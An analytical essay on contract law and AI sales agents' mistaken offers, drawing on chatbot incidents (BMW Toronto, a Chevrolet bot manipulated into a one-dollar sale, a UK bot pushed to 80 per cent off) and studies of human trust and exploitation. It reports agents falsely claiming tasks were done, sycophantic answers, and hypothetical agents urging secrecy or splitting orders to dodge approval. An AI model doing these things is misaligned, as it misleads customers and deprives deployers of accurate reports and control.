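The buyer is in a better position to estimate *b*. If the supplier has announced a clearance sale in which one genuine offer in 20 is 90 per cent off, the 89 per cent in the second row falls to about 7.5 per cent. A first-time buyer who doesn't know what pumps cost learns little from the price, so their estimate of the probability of a mistake stays close to *p*.

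If *p* in the formula is the agent's true error rate, a supplier could escape more contracts by using a worse agent, because the buyer would have more reason to doubt a low price. It makes more sense for *p* to be the error rate that the buyer could reasonably have assumed. The buyer can't see the supplier's test results, and a supplier who ignored them shouldn't benefit from them.

It is less clear how high the probability must be. O'Gorman (2014), in *Contract Law and the Hand Formula*, notes that under the American Restatement a person can have reason to know something that is less than 50 per cent likely, if the chance is substantial. The 29 per cent in the first row might therefore be enough. The Restatement gives little guidance on what counts as substantial, so O'Gorman turns to the Hand formula from negligence law, which requires a precaution if it costs less than the harm it can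 be expected to prevent.

Suppose asking about the price costs the buyer 10 euros in staff time. The harm that asking could prevent is the 600 euros wasted on the lorry. It doesn't include the supplier's loss on the price, because that loss is the buyer's gain. The expected harm is then about 170 euros at a price of 40 and 3 euros at a price of 360, so the buyer should ask about the first price and can accept the second. If the supplier's whole loss on the sale counted as harm, the expected harm would be over 10,000 euros at a price of 40 (29 per cent of 36,000) and 20 euros at a price of 360, so the buyer would have to query even a routine discount.

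No court will have such exact figures, but the parties can bring evidence on each one, such as how often suppliers in the trade really sell at a tenth of the usual price.

### The BMW and the loan balance

In June 2026 the Canadian broadcaster CBC reported that a car dealership had withdrawn an offer because an AI chatbot had made it. The customer, Zack Giacomelli, had bought a used 2021 BMW X3 from BMW Toronto in 2023. It developed serious problems, and while it was in the dealership's workshop, he asked online about selling it back.

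According to Jalopnik's *AI Chatbot Makes Reasonable Buy-Back Offer, Dealer Revokes It*, he received a text from "Quinn from BMW Toronto", which confirmed the amount he owed on his car loan. Quinn then offered him 27,162.79 Canadian dollars, exactly the same amount. Giacomelli asked for 28,500 to see what would happen. Quinn replied that this seemed reasonable and that "the team" would consider it, then added, "Let's lock in today at 3:30." (The Autopian's *BMW Dealership Honors Terrible Deal Made By Its AI Chatbot* gives the counteroffer as 28,000.)

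Moments later a salesperson called to say that Quinn was a chatbot, the offer was a mistake, and the dealership would pay about 20,000 dollars at most. Sales manager Scott Shadbolt later told CBC that an employee's miscommunication had led Quinn to treat the loan balance as the dealership's offer. After CBC got in touch, the dealership reinstated the offer of 27,162.79 dollars and Giacomelli accepted, without a court ruling on whether the dealership had to honor it.

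In hindsight, the match with the loan reveals the mistake, because a used car's valuation is very unlikely to equal the owner's debt to the cent. But the match had an innocent explanation at the time, because Quinn's texts, as quoted in The Autopian, described the deal as "no money owing, and no cash back". A dealership that wants to take back a car and clear the customer's loan would naturally offer the loan balance, so a customer who reads those words has no particular reason to look for another explanation.

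The price was about 36 per cent above what the dealership was willing to pay. Giacomelli knew that the car needed expensive repairs, so he should have expected a lower offer. But the dealership had the car in its own workshop and presumably knew more about its condition than he did. Used cars have no list price to compare with. Canadian Auto Dealer's *It's okay to stub your toe* (2026) suggests that anyone with basic used-car experience might have caught the error. That would count heavily against another car dealer, but less against Giacomelli, who is a funeral director.

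Quinn's reaction to the counteroffer was odder. Car dealers don't usually call a higher price reasonable without haggling, so the reply was some evidence that nobody was really valuing the car. The evidence was weak, though, because the counteroffer was only about 5 per cent higher.

Under section 26 of the Restatement, reproduced in the University of Toledo's *Contracts in U.S. Common Law*, a statement is not an offer if the recipient has reason to know that the speaker won't be bound until they agree again. By the same reasoning, the mention of "the team" meant that Giacomelli couldn't treat the 28,500 as settled while the team was still considering it.

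His counteroffer also put the original price in doubt, because in common law systems a counteroffer normally ends the offer it responds to. *BMW Dealer Forced to Pay $5,000 Extra for Used X3* (Edelstein, 2026) reports that a lawyer consulted by CBC thought the seller could still reasonably believe he had a deal, since Quinn had arranged a meeting to "lock in" the sale. This argument has some force, but locking in a deal at 3:30 could also mean that it would not be final until then, and Quinn didn't say which price would be locked in. The safest inference was that the dealership was still willing to pay at least 27,162.79.

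Quinn never identified itself as AI, according to Carscoops. As far as Giacomelli could tell, he was texting with a salesperson, so the dealership could hardly blame him for ignoring the known weaknesses of chatbots. Disclosure might not have helped the dealership much. Shadbolt said Quinn was only supposed to relay offers made by people, and a customer who knew this would have had more reason to trust the figure, since a person would have chosen it.

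On balance, nothing Giacomelli saw should have put him on notice that 27,162.79 was a mistake. But he shouldn't necessarily get the money. He learned of the mistake almost at once, so he had little time to spend anything in reliance on the offer, and under a rule like Germany's the dealership could probably have cancelled a concluded sale at very little cost.

### Errors the recipient brought about

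Giacomelli did nothing to cause Quinn's mistake. In 2023, by contrast, a user set out to make a Chevrolet dealership's chatbot agree to something absurd. Futurism's *Wheeling and Dealing* reports that the chatbot accepted one dollar for a 2024 Tahoe, a large SUV, and called this "a legally binding offer". The dealership didn't honour it. A Business Insider article in the AI Incident Database describes the agreement as not legally binding. Fullpath, which supplied the chatbot, shut it down on that dealership's website.

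The price alone would have put the user on notice, because dealerships don't sell new SUVs for a dollar. The user also knew that the chatbot had agreed because it had been manipulated. Its assurance that the offer was binding gave the user no more reason to rely on the offer, since it came from the same manipulated conversation.

A British case from early 2026, known from the business owner's post on Reddit, is less clear-cut. A customer got the chatbot on the owner's website to grant a 25 per cent discount and then to keep raising it until it reached 80 per cent. *The Bot Gave Away the Store* reports that the customer spent an hour on this and that the chatbot produced a discount code. The ordering system rejected the code. The customer then paid a deposit on an order worth thousands of pounds and wrote the code in the comments. The owner cancelled the order and refunded the deposit.

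According to dev.ua, the chatbot's job was to help visitors navigate the site, register orders and take contact details. The customer threatened to sue, and that threat might have been worth taking seriously if the customer had stopped at a 25 per cent discount. Shops often give discounts of that size, and a customer can't see that a chatbot has no permission to do so. A discount that keeps growing while the customer offers nothing more in return is much harder to believe.

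The rejected code is even stronger evidence. The shop's own ordering system had just contradicted its chatbot, so the customer at least had to ask which was right. In the customer's favour, they wrote the code in the comments, where the owner would see it. On the most charitable reading, the customer was asking the owner to accept the order at 80 per cent off, and the owner refused.

An hour of bargaining is not improper in itself. If a buyer persuades a human salesperson to give a 25 per cent discount by mentioning a competitor's price or promising a larger order, the supplier is bound even if it later thinks the salesperson conceded too much. A supplier that lets an AI agent negotiate has accepted that buyers will try to persuade the agent, and should bear the risk that they succeed.

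Manufacturing an error is different because the buyer knows the resulting "yes" is no evidence of what the supplier wants. A buyer who exploits a flaw in how the software handles messages would get the same answer whether or not the supplier wanted the deal. Under the American Restatement, the buyer's fault in causing the mistake can also take the place of reason to know of it.

To separate the two, it helps to imagine the buyer making the same case to a competent human salesperson. "I'll take 200 if you come down to 350" would make sense to that person, but a message that works only because the listener is software would not. False claims are also improper, even though they can fool people, because lying about a competitor's price is misrepresentation whether the seller is a person or software.

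Buyers can also push an AI agent into a mistake without meaning to. In the experiment by Zhu and colleagues, the agent based on o4-mini sold below cost only when the buyer's budget was 20 per cent below the seller's cost, and then only sometimes. The agent based on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, sold below cost in almost 18.5 per cent of negotiations with such buyers. The buyers' agents couldn't see the seller's costs and were bargaining with the money they had. A human buyer who did the same would have persuaded the agent, not tricked it, even though the seller lost money.

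Leading questions are harder to classify. A customer who asks "I have 60 days to return these, don't I?" may get a yes because AI models tend to echo a user's stated views, a fault known as sycophancy. An honest customer who doesn't know this would believe the answer. But someone who asks five times, is told no four times and relies on the fifth answer has seen the agent contradict itself and should check before buying.

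### Misalignment behind ordinary messages

A misaligned AI agent may show none of these signs, as when the pump agent offers 380 euros just to close a sale. Genuine offers at 380 are common, so the price is little evidence that something is wrong. The buyer should therefore be able to keep the deal. The supplier can notice the problem much more easily because it can compare thousands of the agent's sales.

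Some messages suggest that the agent isn't serving its deployer. For example, it might ask the buyer not to mention a discount to the sales team, or propose splitting an order so that each part stays below the amount that needs a manager's approval. Such requests are strong signs because an honest seller rarely has a reason to make them. They would be just as suspicious coming from a human salesperson, and apparent authority doesn't protect an outsider who has good reason to think an agent is working against its principal.

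Revealing its deployer's lowest acceptable price is a weaker sign that an agent is misaligned. The buyers' agents that revealed their budgets in the experiment by Zhu and colleagues seem just to have been bad at keeping information confidential.

A recipient who has doubts will usually ask the agent itself, but its answer proves little. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, studied 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations by agents from eight model families, including Claude, GPT and Gemini. A program checked the database at the end of each conversation to see whether the agent had done what the customer needed. In 45 to 48 per cent of the cases where airline and retail agents had failed, they told the customer that the job was done. In one type of false message, the agent announced a refund of 686 dollars that was not recorded in the database.

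Most conversations succeeded, so these false reports made up about a tenth of all the airline and retail conversations. Models differed widely, with GPT-5.2 falsely reporting success in 13 per cent of its failures and Qwen3-Max-Thinking in 79 per cent. The Qwen model reasons at length before it answers, but it tended to use that reasoning to explain why the action should have worked instead of checking whether it had.

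An agent may make these false reports because it failed to notice that an action didn't go through, rather than because it is misaligned, but the cause makes no difference to the customer.

Users describe similar problems outside simulations. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) classified users' accounts of agents going wrong and found that in 10.3 per cent, the agent claimed to have done something it had not. In another 3.1 per cent, the agent misdescribed its own tools or abilities, such as whether it could send email. People mostly post about failures, so these figures don't show how often agents make these errors overall.

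Developers have found the problem too. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) notes that OpenAI lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours of GPT-5.6 in coding work. It also quotes Anthropic's acknowledgement that Claude Opus 5 "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them". A subagent is another AI agent that the main one has given part of a task. If the pump agent writes "I've checked with pricing", "pricing" may be a second AI agent whose answer the first one never verified.

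### Checking outside the agent

An agent's confirmation of its own price may be weak evidence that the price is right. In the earlier example, 400 of the 449 offers at 40 euros were mistaken and 49 were genuine. Suppose the buyer asks the agent whether the price is right, and it confirms all the genuine prices and nine out of ten of the mistaken ones. The confirmed offers then include 360 mistaken ones and 49 genuine ones, so the confirmation lowers the probability of a mistake only from 89 to 88 per cent.

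The buyer might instead ask a sales clerk who confirms the genuine prices and approves only one in a hundred mistaken ones. That would leave 4 mistaken offers and 49 genuine ones, so the probability of a mistake would be 7.5 per cent. These rates are also invented, but the result depends mainly on how often the person or system answering would approve a wrong price.

A useful check therefore has to involve a person who can judge the price or a record that the agent didn't produce. The buyer could call the number on the supplier's website or look at the published price list. An order confirmation helps only if the order system draws on its own prices rather than a figure the agent filled in. A clerk who just reads the agent's note back to the buyer doesn't help. In the Digilandmall case, one of the printer buyers found the same wrong price on a related website, which didn't independently confirm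 it.

Having a second AI read the conversation is also unreliable. Advani asked five AI models to spot false reports of success. On a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect, the best model scored 0.64. The models tended to accept an agent's report when it ended confidently. A simple statistical program trained on the wording of earlier conversations did much better. When each method could flag a tenth of the conversations for human review, the program caught 72 per cent of the false reports and the best AI model caught 13 per cent. But half of the program's alarms were false, and it needed examples from the same line of business to work well.

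False reports were much rarer in the telecom part of the simulation, where the customer could independently check the outcome, and made up only 3 per cent of failures. Advani warns that this was a single setting with 15 false reports, so something else about telecom tasks could explain the difference.

The buyer should also say what seems wrong. "Just confirming our order for 100 pumps" invites a routine yes, even from a person. "Your price is 40 euros each, but I've always paid 400. Is that right?" makes the discrepancy hard to overlook. If a clerk says yes to that, the buyer has good grounds for relying on the price, even if the clerk is wrong.

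When a deployer offers no way to reach a person, it has chosen to make its agent the only source of answers. If that agent quotes a somewhat unusual price for pumps, a buyer who asks it a clear question about the price has done about as much as anyone could expect. If the price is a tenth of normal, the agent's assurance removes almost none of the doubt, and the buyer should at least wait for an invoice or delivery before reselling the pumps.

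### Signs by strength

A sign is strong if it is much more common in mistaken or disloyal messages than in genuine ones. On that basis, the signs rank roughly as follows, starting with the strongest:

| Sign | Why it has this weight |
|---|---|
| The recipient deliberately produced the error | The recipient knows that the answer isn't evidence of what the deployer wants |
| The message contradicts itself, as in "400 less 10 per cent is 40" | At least one figure must be wrong, and the recipient can see it |
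| The deployer's own records or systems contradict the message | One of the two is wrong, though it may not be the agent |
| The price is far outside the normal range, with no explanation | Genuine prices like this are rare, but only someone who knows the trade can tell |
| The agent asks for secrecy or suggests a way around approval | Honest sellers seldom do this, though an agent may word a harmless request badly |
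| The agent offers something well outside its apparent job | It may lack authority even if nothing has malfunctioned |
| The agent answers the same question differently | Prices and policies do change, but rarely within one conversation |
| The agent concedes quickly and asks for nothing in return | Many AI agents bargain poorly over perfectly genuine deals |
| The discount is ordinary, or the recipient merely knows that AI makes mistakes | Neither is a reason to doubt this message in particular |

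The order can change with the facts. A price 95 per cent below normal is stronger evidence than a contradiction with a web page that looks years out of date.

Several weak signs can also put a recipient on notice together, if they don't all have the same cause. Quinn's generous price and its match with the loan balance both came from confusing two numbers, so a customer who had noticed the match would have learned little more from the price. But if Quinn had also asked the customer to keep the offer from the sales staff, that would have been a separate reason to call the dealership before 3:30.

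## How people trust automated messages and exploit their errors

A strange price alerts a buyer to a possible mistake only if the buyer notices it. Researchers have tested how well people judge AI messages and what they do when a machine makes a mistake in their favour. Most participants were online volunteers who played for small sums or imagined a purchase. No published experiment appears to have tested legally binding offers from a business's AI agent, so the evidence about how buyers respond to such offers is indirect.

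### Telling right answers from wrong ones

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how well people can tell when a language model is right. The researchers recorded the probabilities that GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and a small version of GPT-4o, all now long out of date, assigned to their answers to hundreds of exam and trivia questions. Users normally don't see these probabilities. The researchers then showed 301 people 40 answers each, with the models' explanations, and asked how likely each answer was to be correct.

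On the exam questions, people generally overestimated the models' accuracy. The choice of questions may explain some of this, because the researchers deliberately included many that the models were unsure about, so the two models answered only 50 and 55 per cent correctly. Someone with a fair idea of how the models did on ordinary questions would have overestimated their accuracy on these.

People were poor at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the choice of questions doesn't explain why. In random pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer, the model's own probability was higher for the correct one about 75 to 78 per cent of the time. People's estimates were higher for the correct one only 59 to 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

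In a second experiment, the researchers varied how long the explanations were and how sure they sounded. Long explanations made people more confident than short ones but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. A detailed paragraph about seals and motors may therefore make the pump agent's price more convincing without making it more likely to be right.

People were much less confident in an answer that came with "I am not sure" than in one that came with "I am somewhat sure". The researchers then kept only the cases where the model's wording happened to match its internal probability, to simulate a model whose wording always did. In these cases, people estimated more accurately how likely the model was to be right, and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their own answers to the questions did not improve, because knowing that the model was probably wrong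 didn't tell them what was right. That would matter less to a pump buyer, who can ask the supplier or not order.

An AI agent that sounds equally sure of everything removes this clue. In *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?*, John, Singh and Panachakel (2026) gave three AI products 60 problems in Indian contract law and asked them to rate their confidence in each verdict from 1 to 10.

| Product | Wrong verdicts out of 60 | Wrong verdicts with confidence of 9 or 10 |
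|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-5.2) | 7 | 4 |
| Perplexity | 14 | 9 |
| Meta AI | 19 | 19 |

Meta AI had a high confidence rating on every verdict it got wrong. In one answer, Perplexity invented a seven-day period to remedy a breach, where the statute required 30 days' written notice. The instructions told each product to answer as a senior judge and give a definitive verdict, which may have inflated the confidence ratings.

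John and colleagues also surveyed 380 Indian law students about their habits, without testing whether they could spot these errors. About 82 per cent knew that submitting invented cases could put them in contempt of court, but 53 per cent said they only sometimes checked what an AI told them. Knowing in general that AI makes mistakes evidently doesn't lead people to check regularly, even when they have a professional reason to.

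Students who had come across invented citations several times rated their checking at 4.2 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.8 for those who never had. Bad experiences may make people more careful. It could also work the other way round, since a student who never looks up a citation is unlikely to discover that it doesn't exist.

### Why average trust can look right

Trust calibration is how closely a person's confidence in a source matches the source's reliability. A person who accepts a wrong answer is over-relying on the source, and one who rejects a right answer is under-relying on it. The same person can do both, and the two errors can cancel out on average.

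Suppose the pump agent answers 100 questions and gets 80 right. The table compares three imaginary buyers. Calibration error is the average gap, in percentage points, between a buyer's confidence in a group of answers and the share of that group that was right.

| Buyer | Confidence in the 80 right answers | Confidence in the 20 wrong answers | Average confidence | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
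| Trusts every answer equally | 80% | 80% | 80% | 0 |
| Doubts the wrong answers | 95% | 20% | 80% | 8 |
| Finds the wrong answers more convincing | 77.5% | 90% | 80% | 36 |

All three buyers trust the agent 80 per cent on average, which is how often it is right. The buyer who trusts every answer equally is even perfectly calibrated, but cannot tell which answers to check and so has to check all of them or none. A survey finding that customers trust a company's chatbot about the right amount would therefore not show that they can spot its mistakes.

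Telling people to trust AI less is not much of a solution either. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), people searched for information with a chatbot that was sometimes wrong. When it was wrong, participants who trusted chatbots more were less likely to reach the right answer, while knowing more about how chatbots work helped. Trust did not hurt participants when the chatbot was right. The chatbot's warmth made no clear difference.

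People can also make more mistakes by relying on a model too little. In the exam part of the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, people chose the model's answer 82 per cent of the time. When they overruled it, they were right in 33 per cent of cases, while the model had been right in 39 per cent. The model was wrong about half the time overall, but most participants lacked expert knowledge of the subjects, so they would have done slightly better by always deferring to it.

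### Whether an AI label makes people more careful

Labelling a message as AI-generated seems to affect people's opinion of the message more than how they act on it. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) reports a survey experiment in which 1,601 Americans read an AI-written message about a public policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some were told that an expert AI model wrote it, some that a human policy expert did, and the rest were told nothing about who wrote it. The messages moved people's views by 9.74 percentage points on average, with no significant difference between the groups.

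*AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) found that people considered a text less accurate when it carried an AI label. The label also made them less interested in the policy the text described, but had no significant effect on their support for it.

These results may not apply to a company's statements about itself. A reader can judge an argument about student athletes on its merits, whoever wrote it, but a customer who reads that returns are free for 60 days can judge that claim only by its source. A label might therefore matter more there, though neither study tested this.

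Labeling a player as AI can matter when people bargain for money. In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026) had groups of three divide 12 points, and any two players could settle the split. All 2,234 participants were human, but the screen presented some of them to the others as AI. Each group played ten rounds, and one randomly chosen round determined the players' bonuses.

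In groups with both labels, players labelled AI earned about 18 per cent less than those labelled human. When a player labelled human faced one opponent of each kind, the opening proposal gave an average of 3.3 points to the "human" and 2.4 to the "AI". People made all the decisions, so the gap can't be due to AI bargaining badly. The gap was about as large when the instructions described the AI as acting on behalf of a person, though the experiment was not precise enough to rule out a modest difference.

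A buyer who knows that an AI is quoting the price may open with a lower offer than they would make to a salesperson. So offering the pump agent 250 euros for a 400-euro pump is weak evidence that the buyer has spotted a malfunction or plans to exploit one.

It is less clear whether labels and warnings keep working once people are used to them. In the bargaining game, the gap did not noticeably shrink over the ten rounds, but those lasted 20 minutes at most. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* reports that the label lowered perceived accuracy by less when the researchers first drew people's attention to the use of AI for writing text. Familiarity might therefore weaken a label's effect, but a reminder within one survey is very different from months of seeing "answers may be wrong" under a chat window. None of these experiments followed people for that long.

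### Noticing a planted error

Some experiments plant an error in an AI's output and record who finds it. In *Is That Clear?* (2026), participants reviewed AI-written responses, some of which contained such an error. In one version, the AI first asked participants clarifying questions about what they wanted.

Without the questions, participants suspected that something was wrong with 73 per cent of the faulty responses. They noticed the specific problem in 50 per cent and mentioned it when requesting changes in 38 per cent. With the questions, the figures were 63, 40 and 30 per cent, but none of the differences was statistically significant.

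The difference was clearer among participants who had answered questions. They reported 23 per cent of the errors closely connected with a question the AI had asked, and 37 per cent of the others. Being asked may have led people to assume the AI had dealt with that point. If the pump agent asks whether the pumps are for salt water and then recommends the wrong seals, the buyer may be less likely to notice than if it had never asked.

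Confirmation questions could have the same weakness. A message such as "That's 100 pumps at 40 euros each. Is that right?" gives the buyer a chance to catch an error, but the buyer may also take it as a sign that the agent has checked the price. The experiment didn't test this kind of question.

In about a quarter of the faulty responses, people without clarifying questions sensed a problem but did not identify it. A buyer with the same vague suspicion may have reason to ask about a quote, but a court applying Singapore's test would find it harder to conclude that the buyer actually knew the price was wrong.

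These participants were reviewing text, not deciding whether to buy something. A customer skimming a quote on a phone might miss more errors, while a wholesaler who knows the usual price would surely catch a missing zero more often. None of the experiments here tested whether people notice an unexplained pricing error in a shopping or customer-service chat.

*AI Agent Behavioral Science* (2025), a research survey, describes an experiment in which people negotiated the price of a car with AI agents. The participants reached a deal in about 60 per cent of the negotiations, and some developed "hacking" techniques that exploited patterns in the agents' behaviour. So at least some people who deal with an AI will look for its weak points without anyone telling them to.

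### Taking advantage of a cooperative machine

Karpus, Krüger and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithm exploitation*, asked whether people treat a cooperative AI as well as a cooperative person. In their Trust game, the first player could end the game with 30 points each or let the second player decide. The second player could then share, which gave them 70 points each, or take 100 and leave the first player with nothing. Each point was worth two US cents. Some of the 403 American participants played with another person, and others played with an AI that the researchers had set to cooperate as often as people did.

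When the first player had cooperated, 75 per cent of second players shared with a person but only 34 per cent with an AI. Distrust doesn't explain the difference, because 79 per cent had expected a person to cooperate and 83 per cent had expected an AI to.

The researchers also tested whether people exploited the AI because they wanted to beat it. They used a game in which a player could finish ahead of a cooperative partner only by giving up some of their own winnings. People cooperated with the AI about as often as with a person (80 and 86 per cent, not a significant difference), which suggests that they took advantage of the AI to increase their own winnings rather than to beat it.

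In another game, the other player had to take a risk purely out of kindness. 43 per cent of participants then returned a person's kindness, and 22 per cent returned an AI's. Those who didn't return it felt much less guilty if the other player was an AI. In a repeat of the Trust game, participants who learned that the AI was earning money for an institution exploited it too. That setup is closer to an agent working for a business.

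This behaviour isn't universal. In *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (2025), Karpus, Shirai and colleagues repeated the Trust game and one other game with 600 people in Japan. Second players shared with an AI in 56 per cent of cases and with a person in 66 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. People who exploited an AI partner in either game rated their guilt at an average of 2.5 on a scale from 0 to 6, compared with 0.7 in the United States.

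The more recent bargaining study by Godazgar and colleagues did not clearly find exploitation either. They had predicted that players in two-player deals would keep more for themselves when their partner was labelled AI. Players kept 5.37 points with an "AI" and 5.26 with a "human", a difference that was not statistically reliable. But the partner in that game could refuse a bad split, while the first player in the Trust game had no further say.

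In these games, taking the larger share was a permitted move and nobody had made a mistake. The extra 30 points in the Trust game were worth 60 cents. A buyer who orders 100 pumps mistakenly priced at 40 euros each stands to gain 36,000 euros at a particular business's expense. The larger sum could make people greedier or make them feel worse about the loss they were causing.

### Keeping the benefit of a pricing error

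A few studies use errors much more like the pump quote. *Artificial Intelligence and Declined Guilt* (Giroux and colleagues, 2022) asked people to imagine billing errors in their favour. In one, a shop charged $1.69 for an item priced at $16.90, the same 90 per cent error as quoting pumps at 40 euros instead of 400. People were most inclined to report the error after being served by a human cashier, less so after being served by an AI, and least so after using an ordinary self-checkout machine. In another experiment, people who thought of AI as more humanlike were somewhat more willing to report the same error when an AI made it.

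In *No one is watching*, Espartel, Rohden and Araújo (2026) used a larger sum. Participants imagined buying a £1,000 laptop with a 10 per cent voucher. A chat agent, either a chatbot or an employee called Alex, mistakenly took off 30 per cent. The confirmation email showed the larger discount and included a note that it didn't fit the shop's pricing policy. Participants then rated how likely they were to keep the extra £200.

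The ratings below are averages on a scale from 1 to 7. A high score means honesty in the first two rows and keeping the money in the last two.

| Imagined error and number of participants | What a high score means | Human | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant bill too low (Giroux and colleagues), 128 | Would not take advantage | 5.00 | 4.12 |
| $16.90 item charged at $1.69 (Giroux and colleagues), 303 | Would report it | 5.60 | 5.03 |
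| £200 extra off a laptop (Espartel and colleagues), 128 | Would keep it | 4.74 | 5.41 |
| The laptop again (Espartel and colleagues), 196 | Would keep it | 4.46 | 4.94 |

In every row, people were less honest towards the AI, although the difference in the last row fell just short of statistical significance. Espartel and colleagues also asked those 196 people to choose between keeping the money and reporting the mistake, and dealing with an AI made no significant difference to their choice.

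Whether a machine had made the error mattered less than the rest of the situation, such as the amount at stake. The average participant leaned towards keeping the laptop discount even with a human employee, and towards reporting the $1.69 charge even with an AI cashier.

Researchers have looked to people's feelings to explain why they exploit an AI's errors. Giroux and colleagues found that people expected to feel less guilty about not reporting an AI's error. Kim, Lee and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *AI increases unethical consumer behavior due to reduced anticipatory guilt*. Espartel and colleagues found that customers felt less judged by an AI. Having people first write about a time they had worried about someone's opinion of them did not change this.

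With another 241 participants, Espartel and colleagues told some that the shop regularly audited its discounts and others that it would never find out. People were again more willing to keep the money if a chatbot had made the error, and being told about the audits did not significantly change that difference. The size of the difference is hard to interpret because the reported spread of answers is too wide for the 7-point scale described in the paper.

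Unlike some other studies, *Who Prices the Beef?* (2025), a conference abstract, reports that people reacted the same way to undercharging by an AI and by an employee. They forgave an employee more easily than an AI for overcharging.

None of these experiments shows people accepting an offer they know is mistaken. The customers in the laptop and $1.69 scenarios discovered the error after the purchase, whereas the rules on mistaken offers mostly depend on what a buyer knew before accepting. The scenarios also made the error obvious, so they can't show how many people would have noticed it on their own. The experiments measure how honest people are once they know about a mistake, mostly through self-reports.

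### From common behaviour to reasonable behaviour

Evidence of how people usually behave is most useful for deciding what a deployer should expect. If long explanations reliably make people more confident, a supplier whose agent writes them should expect buyers to believe the agent. The supplier can't easily argue that no sensible person would have trusted the answer when its software was designed to answer that way.

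In the experiment on policy texts, an AI label made people think a text was less accurate. This doesn't refute the Hamm court's view that many consumers particularly trust computers, because the court was considering a company's own chatbot. But it is a reason not to assume that people trust machines equally in every setting.

A common error can still be unreasonable. Suppose 60 out of 100 pump wholesalers accept a quote of 40 euros without noticing the missing zero because they approve quotes in batches. Each of them knows the usual price and could have questioned the quote in a one-line message. Even though most of the wholesalers were careless, a court could still expect them to have noticed the error.

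Someone can also reasonably rely on an answer that turns out to be wrong. The exam participants who deferred to the model were often misled, but they had little knowledge of their own and did even worse when they overruled it. A high error rate alone doesn't show that people were careless, because that depends on what information they had and how easily they could have checked the answer.

Most of the participants were also unlike the buyers in a commercial dispute. To find out what a reasonable pump buyer would infer, a court could learn more from an experiment with actual buyers, including some new to the trade. They would receive quotes from an AI agent or a salesperson at 10, 50 or 90 per cent below the usual price, spend real money, and be able to ask questions first. The researchers would record what each buyer thought before ordering. The results would show how large an error has to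 be before buyers with different levels of experience notice it, but not how much care the law should require of them.

Exploitation needs different treatment, because a court wouldn't excuse it just because it is common. In the Trust game, 66 per cent of American players and 44 per cent of Japanese players took advantage of a cooperative AI. If such figures set the standard, a buyer could keep the benefit of a known mistake in one country but not in another, and a supplier would lose protection if it replaced its clerks with software, because customers feel less guilty about cheating software.

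The figures do weaken a buyer's argument that they would have told the supplier if they had realised 40 euros was a mistake. Many people say they would keep quiet about an error they noticed, particularly one made by an AI, so silence is poor evidence that the buyer didn't know.

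## Which standard should govern

Suppose a court accepts that the pump agent's quote was the supplier's own, and now has to decide whether the buyer could rely on it. It could apply one of four rules:

- *The employee rule.* The buyer may read the message and rely on it as if a human employee in the same job had written it.
- *The discount rule.* The buyer may rely on the message less than on an employee's, because an AI wrote it, and must check anything important elsewhere.
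- *The actual-knowledge rule.* The message binds the supplier unless the buyer actually knew it was wrong.
- *The checking rule.* The buyer may rely on the message unless specific signs of error make a cheap check worthwhile. A buyer who skips that check can't hold the supplier to the message.

Singapore's test for mistaken prices is close to the actual-knowledge rule, and the American reason-to-know test is closer to the checking rule. None of the four rules settles whether a supplier who escapes the contract has to pay for the buyer's lorry.

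### Treating the agent like an employee

The argument for the employee rule is that replacing a clerk with software should leave the buyer's position unchanged, because the supplier chose the switch and the buyer had no say in it. The buyer could have relied on the clerk. If the supplier owed less after the switch, it would save the clerk's wages and also shift some of its risk to customers.

Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, defend the main premise by arguing that people should not get a lower duty of care by using an AI agent instead of a human one, and that a principal can't object to a contract because it didn't know what its AI agent was doing. Zhai's view that ordinary contract law can deal with unexpected output also supports this premise. Jalopnik quotes the Toronto litigator Tanya Walker making a similar point, that "a bot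 is just like an employee". Edelstein reports that Giacomelli, the customer in the BMW case, told CBC that if dealerships replace employees with AI, "they need to be honoring what that AI says".

The rule is also fairly predictable, because courts have long experience with clerks. And it works when the recipient can't tell who is writing, as Giacomelli couldn't.

The weakness of the employee rule is that a clerk's message is often better evidence than the same message from an AI agent. Suppose the pump agent explains that 40 euros is a clearance price. If a clerk said this, it would remove most of the doubt about the price, since few clerks invent clearance sales. An AI agent that invented the price could just as easily have invented the sale. The employee rule still lets a buyer who knows this treat the explanation as if a clerk had given it.

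A defender can reply that the supplier chose software that writes like a clerk and could have stopped it from explaining prices. That reply is convincing for ordinary messages, but less so when the buyer already has a strong reason for doubt and only the same agent has offered reassurance.

The employee rule also doesn't determine how obvious an error has to be, because legal systems disagree about that even for human clerks. If a clerk leaves a zero off a price and the buyer honestly doesn't notice, the buyer can keep the bargain in Singapore but may lose it in the United States.

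### Relying less because an AI wrote it

The argument for the discount rule starts from the premise that reliance on a message is reasonable only if a reasonable person would believe it. AI agents sometimes make things up in a confident tone, and most people have heard this, so a reasonable person would believe the agents less and check more.

No scholar appears to have clearly defended this rule for what a business's AI agent tells customers. Arguments for something like it have come mostly from defendants, such as Air Canada, which pointed to the correct information on its website.

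Ayres and Balkin come closest to supporting the rule in their discussion of defamation. They think a person who asks a language model for damaging material about someone should expect invented answers and take reasonable steps to verify them before publishing. In 2024 they considered relying on such output "unwarranted", though they expected that to change for some models once errors became rare. But the person they describe chose the model, wrote the prompt and spread the result, and the pump buyer did none of these things. Toomey objects to enforcing deals between language models when there is no human purpose behind the deals. That objection doesn't support the rule either, because a supplier set the pump agent to work.

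The discount rule would reward bad software, since a supplier with a notoriously unreliable agent would owe its customers the least. A court could avoid this by basing the discount on the reliability of AI agents in general, but it would then discount an unusually good agent's statements as much as any other agent's.

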